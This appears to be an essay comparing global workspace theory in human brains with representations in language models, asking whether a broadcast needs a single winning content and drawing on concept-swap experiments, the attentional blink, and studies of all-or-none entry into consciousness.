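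Researchers report that the question a model is given changes which concepts are easy to read inside it. When the model is shown a picture of a bicycle, for example, either the object or its colour can become easier to read, depending on the question. Replacing a concept inside the model can also change its answers, including in tasks that need several steps. The researchers found these patterns in several families of models.

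Here the task selects the content, which is different from settling between rivals, because a bicycle and its colour are compatible and a model could bring one forward without excluding the other. The order of learning is more informative. In a model that Huang and Wang trained themselves, concepts became readable early in training, but reliable selection developed later. A shared format for concepts is evidently not enough for selection, which the model also has to learn. Their lens would also suit the contrast test that Dehaene and Naccache propose, since it shows what the image network contains before the question has any influence.

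### Forcing a blend into the workspace

These experiments show that language models often settle, but not that they would do worse if they didn't. To show that, researchers have to keep a blend in the workspace layers and measure what it costs. The swaps by Gurnee and colleagues replace one content with another, so they leave a single winner in place. Their method could produce a blend with a small change, because it allows swaps of any strength. Suppose the residual stream initially has a strength of 1 for "spider" and 0 for "ant":

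| Strength of the swap | Spider | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full | 0 | 1 |
| Double | −1 | 2 |

A model asked for the number of legs could respond to a half-strength swap in several ways. If it gives 8 and 6 about equal probability, its later layers can keep the two animals separate. If it answers 7, those layers average the two, like the walker who steers into the tree. If it gives unrelated answers, they can't make coherent use of the blend. The researchers would have to renew the blend at every workspace layer, because the network might otherwise resolve it into one animal and the test would again measure a single content. They would also need a control that makes an equally large change but adds a compatible content, such as the spider's colour, because any large change can disturb a network.

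Some existing results hint at the outcome. When a full swap failed in the questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the original answer usually still ranked first, but the answer that matched the new content often appeared lower down. One explanation is that the swap changed only part of the model's representation, leaving a mixture from which the model derived two separate answers. Xiong and colleagues inserted averaged task vectors, which also led to two correct answers, along with more irrelevant ones. Neither result suggests that the later layers can't use a blend, but the irrelevant answers suggest that blending introduces errors.

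The same method could test whether readers need a common winner. Researchers could hold a blend of half "France" and half "China" in place and ask for one sentence that gives the country's capital, language and currency. If the model writes "Paris", "Chinese" and "euro", its readers have resolved the blend differently, and settling on one country before broadcast would have prevented the error. If the three answers always match, the readers may share a rule for resolving the blend, or the first answer may influence the others, because the model reads its own words as it writes. Asking for each item in a separate run with the same blend would rule out the second explanation.

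## Does the human limit show what a broadcast needs?

The best-known evidence for a single winner comes from people. Dehaene and Naccache describe the human workspace as a bottleneck that can attend to only one representation at a time, which they use to explain why people absorbed in one task can fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. If this limit follows from what a broadcast is for, every system with a workspace should have it. But the limit could instead come from how brains are built, in which case a different kind of system might not have it. Nerve speed is a limit of this second kind, since the fastest human nerves carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second and no one takes that slowness to be a requirement for thinking.

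### The attentional blink

People often miss the second of two targets that appear in quick succession, an effect psychologists call the attentional blink. *Attention-Setting and Human Mental Function* describes a version in which a person watches a stream of characters, each shown for about 100 milliseconds, and has to remember the two letters among the digits. People typically report the first letter more than 85% of the time, but they can miss the second up to 60% more often than the first. The effect is largest when the letters are 200 to 300 milliseconds apart and fades by about 500 milliseconds.

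*The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes* explains the blink with a bottleneck, but notes that there are rival theories. On this account, an early stage of vision processes many items in parallel, but a later stage, which memory and perhaps awareness depend on, has limited capacity. While the first letter occupies the later stage, the second letter has to wait, and the characters that follow it can overwrite it.

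Waiting could also explain the delayed second response in the psychological refractory period. Suppose each task takes 100 milliseconds of perception, 200 in the bottleneck and 100 to produce a response, so either task alone takes 400. If the second task starts 50 milliseconds after the first, it has to wait 150 milliseconds for the bottleneck to clear, and so takes 550 in total. Marti, Sigman and Dehaene argued in 2012 that the same bottleneck in the cortex underlies both this delay and the attentional blink. If so, whether the second content arrives late or not at all depends on how long the specialised processes can preserve it.

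The conference abstract *Consciousness at a Price* (Lamy, 2017) links the blink more directly to awareness. It reports that consciously perceiving the first event is necessary and sufficient for impaired processing of the second, whereas directing spatial attention to the first is neither. We would expect this if the first content occupied the workspace.

However, a second target that comes immediately after the first often escapes the blink, and the two letters seem to enter memory together. A defender of a single winner can call the pair one content, but it would be odd if a K and an R were one content when 100 milliseconds apart and two when 250 milliseconds apart. The timing of entry seems to matter more than the number of items.

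Some people don't show the blink in the usual version of the task. *Quick Minds Slowed Down* (Martens, Korucuoglu and colleagues, 2010) found evidence that these people use the difference between letters and digits to select targets early. When they had to select targets by rotation, which the brain processes later, they too showed a substantial blink. Part of the limit therefore depends on how easily a person can pick out the targets.

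The blink is also a stricter limit than the functional arguments for a single winner predict, because those arguments concern conflicting contents. "A K, then an R" contains no conflict, and the task requires both letters. If a workspace excluded only contents that its readers could not use together, both letters should enter it.

People also perform some mental operations one after another, such as doubling 7 and then subtracting 3. This is weaker evidence for a limit on broadcast, because the subtraction uses the result of the doubling. Any system that followed these steps would have to do them in that order, even if its workspace could hold a hundred numbers.

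### Is entry all-or-none?

In *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, Sergent and Dehaene (2004) asked people to rate the visibility of words during the attentional blink on a continuous scale. People used the scale as if it were all-or-none. They either identified a word as well as they identified words outside the blink, or did not detect it at all.

Dehaene (2026) describes the brain responses in a related experiment from 2005. Early visual responses, at 96 and 180 milliseconds, were the same for seen and unseen words. The responses diverged suddenly at around 270 milliseconds, and the difference became all-or-none in later waves at 436 and 576 milliseconds.

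Ratings also formed two clusters in the 2007 experiment with masked digits, which Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene report in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*. Ratings exceeded 25% of the scale on 0.3% of trials with no digit and on 97.4% of trials with the longest gap between digit and mask. At intermediate gaps, ratings near 25% were rare, and most of the change from "not seen" to "seen" occurred between gaps of 33 and 66 milliseconds.

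Other experiments found many intermediate ratings. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* lists masked words and shapes, moving dots and faint gratings among the stimuli that produced them. One study also failed to replicate the lack of intermediate ratings for words during the blink. A model in which evidence varies only continuously described visibility judgments adequately, so explaining them does not require all-or-none entry.

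Overgaard (2006), in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, responded to Sergent and Dehaene by comparing different ways of asking people what they had seen. Windey and Cleeremans (2015), in *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, treat the spread of ratings that resulted as evidence for intermediate experiences. They suggest that simple features enter awareness gradually, while words and numbers enter all at once. For example, someone who glimpses part of the word "BOW" in red ink can see the red clearly, but cannot see the word until enough of every letter is visible.

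To test this, Windey, Cleeremans and their colleagues gave people different tasks with the same stimuli. Accuracy and visibility rose more abruptly when people judged numbers than when they judged colours. In a later comparison, people also used the middle of the scale more often in the simpler task. But another study, which compared colours with words, found no such difference, so support for their view is mixed.

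A word can also appear more abruptly than its letters without any ignition. Suppose a person sees each letter of a four-letter word independently, with the same probability. As that probability rises from 50% to 80% and then 95%, the chance of seeing the whole word rises from 6% to 41% and then 81%. So all-or-none reports may reflect the structure of a word as much as the way it enters the workspace.

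Some experiments try to avoid this problem by using colours, which vary continuously. In one, people watched a rapid stream of coloured circles and reported the colours of two squares among them. Researchers divided the errors into random guesses and small errors around the correct colour. During the blink, guesses became more common but the small errors did not noticeably grow, so the researchers concluded that the second square's colour was either present or absent.

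*Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound* challenges this conclusion. According to its model of noisy neurons, this method can measure the small errors only up to a maximum size, and the errors outside the blink were already close to that maximum. A weaker signal could therefore appear in the analysis as extra guesses, even if the brain still represented the colour faintly. The blink result is compatible with all-or-none entry but does not establish it.

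### Sounds at the threshold

Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) provide stronger evidence in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, because they tested for two kinds of brain response without relying only on ratings. They played vowels in noise at different volumes to 20 people and recorded brain activity with 64 scalp electrodes. In one session, people identified each vowel and rated how well they heard it. In the other, they heard the same sounds but had no task involving them.

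The experiment looked at how much the response to the same sound varied between trials. Suppose a faint sound produces a strong response of 1 on half the trials and no response on the others, so the average is 0.5. A gradual transition could give the same average by producing a response of 0.5 on every trial. But with random noise of 0.2 around each response, the standard deviation is about 0.54 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. A sudden transition should therefore make responses most variable near the threshold.

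From about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the sound, variability peaked near the threshold. A formal comparison favoured a gradual model before 250 milliseconds, a model with two distinct states for most of the next 450 milliseconds, and the gradual model again from 700 to 900 milliseconds. When people did not hear a sound, the late response stayed close to its level when no sound was played, even if the sound was louder. When they did hear it, the response grew with volume. This fits Dehaene and Naccache's view that a content's intensity can vary even though its presence is all-or-none.

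In the session without a task, a large late wave that normally accompanies reports disappeared, but other activity lasted until about 700 milliseconds, and its variability still peaked near the threshold. This activity also predicted people's answers when the experimenters occasionally asked what was on their minds. Motor areas were active only when people had to report the sounds, whereas temporal and lower prefrontal areas were active in both sessions. The sudden transition therefore does not seem to come from the decision to report.

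The experiment gives good evidence that entry is discrete, at least for simple sounds. Unlike the mixed-country sentences in Claude, the same sound produced both kinds of response in the same person. Sergent and colleagues also found similar dynamics in five more people who heard pure tones, so the result does not depend on how people categorise vowels.

But it leaves open whether a sound that enters pushes something else out. When asked what was on their minds, people had to choose one of four answers: the sound, the other tasks, their own thoughts, or nothing. They chose the sound 19% of the time. Someone aware of both a sound and a thought could report only one of them.

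### Two contents in one brain

Binocular rivalry tests exclusion more directly because each eye receives a different picture, giving two candidates at once. Baars and colleagues describe recordings in macaques by Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, who used a related method called flash suppression, in which the animal also perceives only one of the two pictures. In most of the neurons recorded in the lateral prefrontal cortex, activity matched the picture the animal perceived. Since workspace neurons are thought to be dense in prefrontal cortex, this supports the view that one candidate largely excludes the other from the workspace. The recordings do not rule out that some trace of the unperceived picture remains there.

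In rivalry, people sometimes see a patchwork instead of one complete picture, such as part of a face on the left and part of a house on the right. Competition is settled separately in each place, so people see only one picture at each location, though the whole percept contains parts of both. This is not a blend in the sense that matters here, because the two pictures do not appear at partial strength in the same place. Seeing both pictures in the same place would be closer to a blend, unless people interpreted one as a transparent object in front of the other.

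Some neurons can also handle two candidate stimuli by alternating between them, as Caruso and colleagues reported in 2018. Averaging can hide this alternation. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times in an interval for stimulus A and 8 times for B. When both are present, it could fire about 14 times in every interval, or 20 times in half the intervals and 8 in the rest. The average is the same, but the second pattern keeps the stimuli separate.

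If workspace neurons alternated this quickly, several contents could take turns within one broadcast, as in von der Malsburg's proposal. The systems that read the broadcast would then need to keep track of the turns. But alternation in neurons that process sights or sounds would not show that the workspace alternates.

Research on memory provides evidence that prefrontal cortex can hold several contents at once. Xie and colleagues reported in 2022 that macaque prefrontal cortex held several remembered items in separate subspaces, which are sets of directions in the space of possible activity patterns. For example, a population of neurons could use one pair of directions for the first item in a sequence and another pair, at right angles to the first, for the next item. The same neurons could then carry both items without interference, and each item's subspace would indicate its position in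 the sequence.

Dehaene and Naccache cite these recordings as a hint that the brain may use overlapping vectors, as language models do. They also mention that the original neuronal workspace theory instead predicted that particular cells partly specialise in particular conscious contents. If the brain uses separate subspaces, a single population of workspace neurons could hold several contents. Someone who thinks a broadcast needs a single winner could still argue that the brain stores several items but broadcasts them one at a time. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that different readers use two of the items at the same moment.

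### Is exclusivity built into the model?

Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux published an early model of the neuronal workspace in 1998. It grew out of the Stroop test, which uses words like "red" printed in green ink. The model's workspace neurons compete by inhibiting each other, as they do in Dehaene and Changeux's later simulation.

A simplified example shows how inhibition can produce a single winner. Suppose two groups of neurons represent contents A and B, and their activity settles at

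*A* = 0.5 + 0.5*A* − *bB*

*B* = 0.4 + 0.5*B* − *bA*.

In each equation, the first number is the group's input, the next term is the support it gives itself, and the last is the inhibition it receives. Activity can't go below 0 or above 1, and *b* is the strength of inhibition. If both groups start at 0, they settle at these values:

| Strength of inhibition | Activity of A | Activity of B |
|---|---|---|
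| 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 or more | 1 | 0 |

With strong inhibition, B disappears even though its input is 80% as strong as A's. The model produces A as the winner without anyone choosing it in advance, but whether there must be a winner depends on the value of *b*, which the modeller chooses.

The modeller also chooses which groups inhibit each other. Suppose group A represents a red square and group B represents the sound of a bell. If every group inhibits every other, A suppresses B. If groups inhibit each other only when they represent incompatible interpretations of the same thing, A and B both remain active.

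Simulations of this kind show how a brain could have a single winner, but not whether a workspace needs one. To find that out, researchers would have to vary the strength and targets of inhibition and measure how well the processes that read the broadcast perform. Without that comparison, the claim that a broadcast needs a single winner is closer to an assumption than a finding.

### Unity and seriality

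A workspace that holds one content at a time has to present different contents one after another. In *The disunity of consciousness*, O'Brien and Opie (1998) argue that theorists usually assume unity and seriality together without making clear what is supposed to be single. They quote Baars's claim that there is "no such thing as true psychological simultaneity of two distinct events". In the same passage, Baars also allows that two events can fuse into one experience.

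O'Brien and Opie compare these ideas to kinds of singing. A soloist sings one note at a time, whereas a choir sings many notes that combine into one sound. Most of the human evidence cited for unity would also fit a choir whose parts are coherent. But a choir need not be serial in the way a soloist is, because one singer can hold a note while the others change theirs, just as a person can keep hearing traffic while reading a series of words.

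They also think that people mistake limits on attention or deliberate thought for limits on consciousness as a whole. Someone walking in the country may follow only one train of thought while seeing the path, hearing birds and feeling the ground. Their argument concerns what experience is like, not what a person can report or use, so a workspace theorist can reply that some of those experiences are not in the workspace. But that reply needs evidence that unattended contents do not reach the readers.

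O'Brien and Opie go further and propose that many separate processes in the brain each make their own contents conscious. They compare this to a recording in which every instrument has its own track. One of their examples is a woman who could no longer see motion after brain damage, although she could still see other visual features. Tea looked frozen to her as she poured it. Other people recovering from damage to the visual cortex saw colours that did not belong to any object.

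These cases show that a content can become conscious before the brain has combined it with others into a coherent scene. That is a problem for theories in which the workspace admits only fully coherent scenes, or in which the same process binds contents and makes them conscious. It is less of a problem for the idea of a shared workspace in general, because the damaged brain could broadcast a colour without an object.

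O'Brien and Opie also quote an example of how strict Baars's idea of consistency can be. If a person hears speech on the left while a glass falls on the right, Baars says that only one of these can be broadcast at any moment, because they conflict in location and content. But two events can happen in different places without contradicting each other, and a person has to combine these two to warn the speaker about the glass. Baars's rule therefore excludes more than incompatible interpretations, and the need to avoid incoherent action does not explain the extra restriction.

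### From people to other systems

Some of an organism's limits are only side effects of its anatomy. This weakens the inference from function, which takes the human limit and evolution's tendency to preserve useful arrangements as evidence that a single content must help a broadcast do its job. Baars and colleagues call small capacity a possible "biological price to pay for global access", which could mean that the limit applies to every global broadcast or only to biological ones.

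The inference from wiring attributes the human limit to the medium that carries the broadcast. Baars and colleagues suggest that groups of neurons may broadcast by synchronising with brain rhythms, "like radio channels competing for a narrow frequency band". The limit would then depend on how many signals those rhythms can keep apart, and a computer that did not use them would not inherit it. Nor would a computer without the brain's feedback loops inherit a limit caused by the time a loop needs to sustain one content before it can accept another.

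Dehaene and Naccache think the brain's physical constraints favoured special cells with long axons, but they also suggest that the workspace may be a "universal computational solution" to the problem of flexible processing. Neither claim shows whether the limit of one content comes from the brain's wiring or from the workspace's function.

Both explanations could also be true. Mutual inhibition might be the mechanism that produces a single winner, and it might have evolved because blends made animals act badly. Finding the mechanism in the brain would therefore not refute the functional explanation. Systems with other hardware provide a better test, because researchers can change the medium while keeping the task the same:

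| Change in an artificial workspace | If broadcast needs a single winner | If brain wiring causes the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Train it without built-in inhibition | Contents still come to exclude each other | Exclusion need not develop |
| Reduce exclusion after training, then retrain the readers | Performance stays worse | Performance can recover |
| Add many more units | Still one content at a time | More contents can enter together |

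On the first test, language models give the functional explanation some support. Dehaene and Naccache note that nobody built a workspace into Claude, yet the J-space emerged during training, and experiments found that it often settles on one reading of an ambiguous word. But Claude learned from text written by people, who usually develop one topic at a time, so this tendency may be an effect of the human limit rather than evidence that a broadcast needs such a limit. A network that learned to control a machine from sensor readings, without human text, would be a cleaner test.

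Experiments on people can also help separate the explanations if they vary whether two contents are compatible. For example, researchers could compare two letters that belong to one word with two possible readings of a single smudged letter, keeping the shapes and timing as similar as possible. If only the rival readings exclude each other, the limit follows the needs of the systems that receive the broadcast. If the compatible letters interfere just as much, shared wiring is the better explanation.
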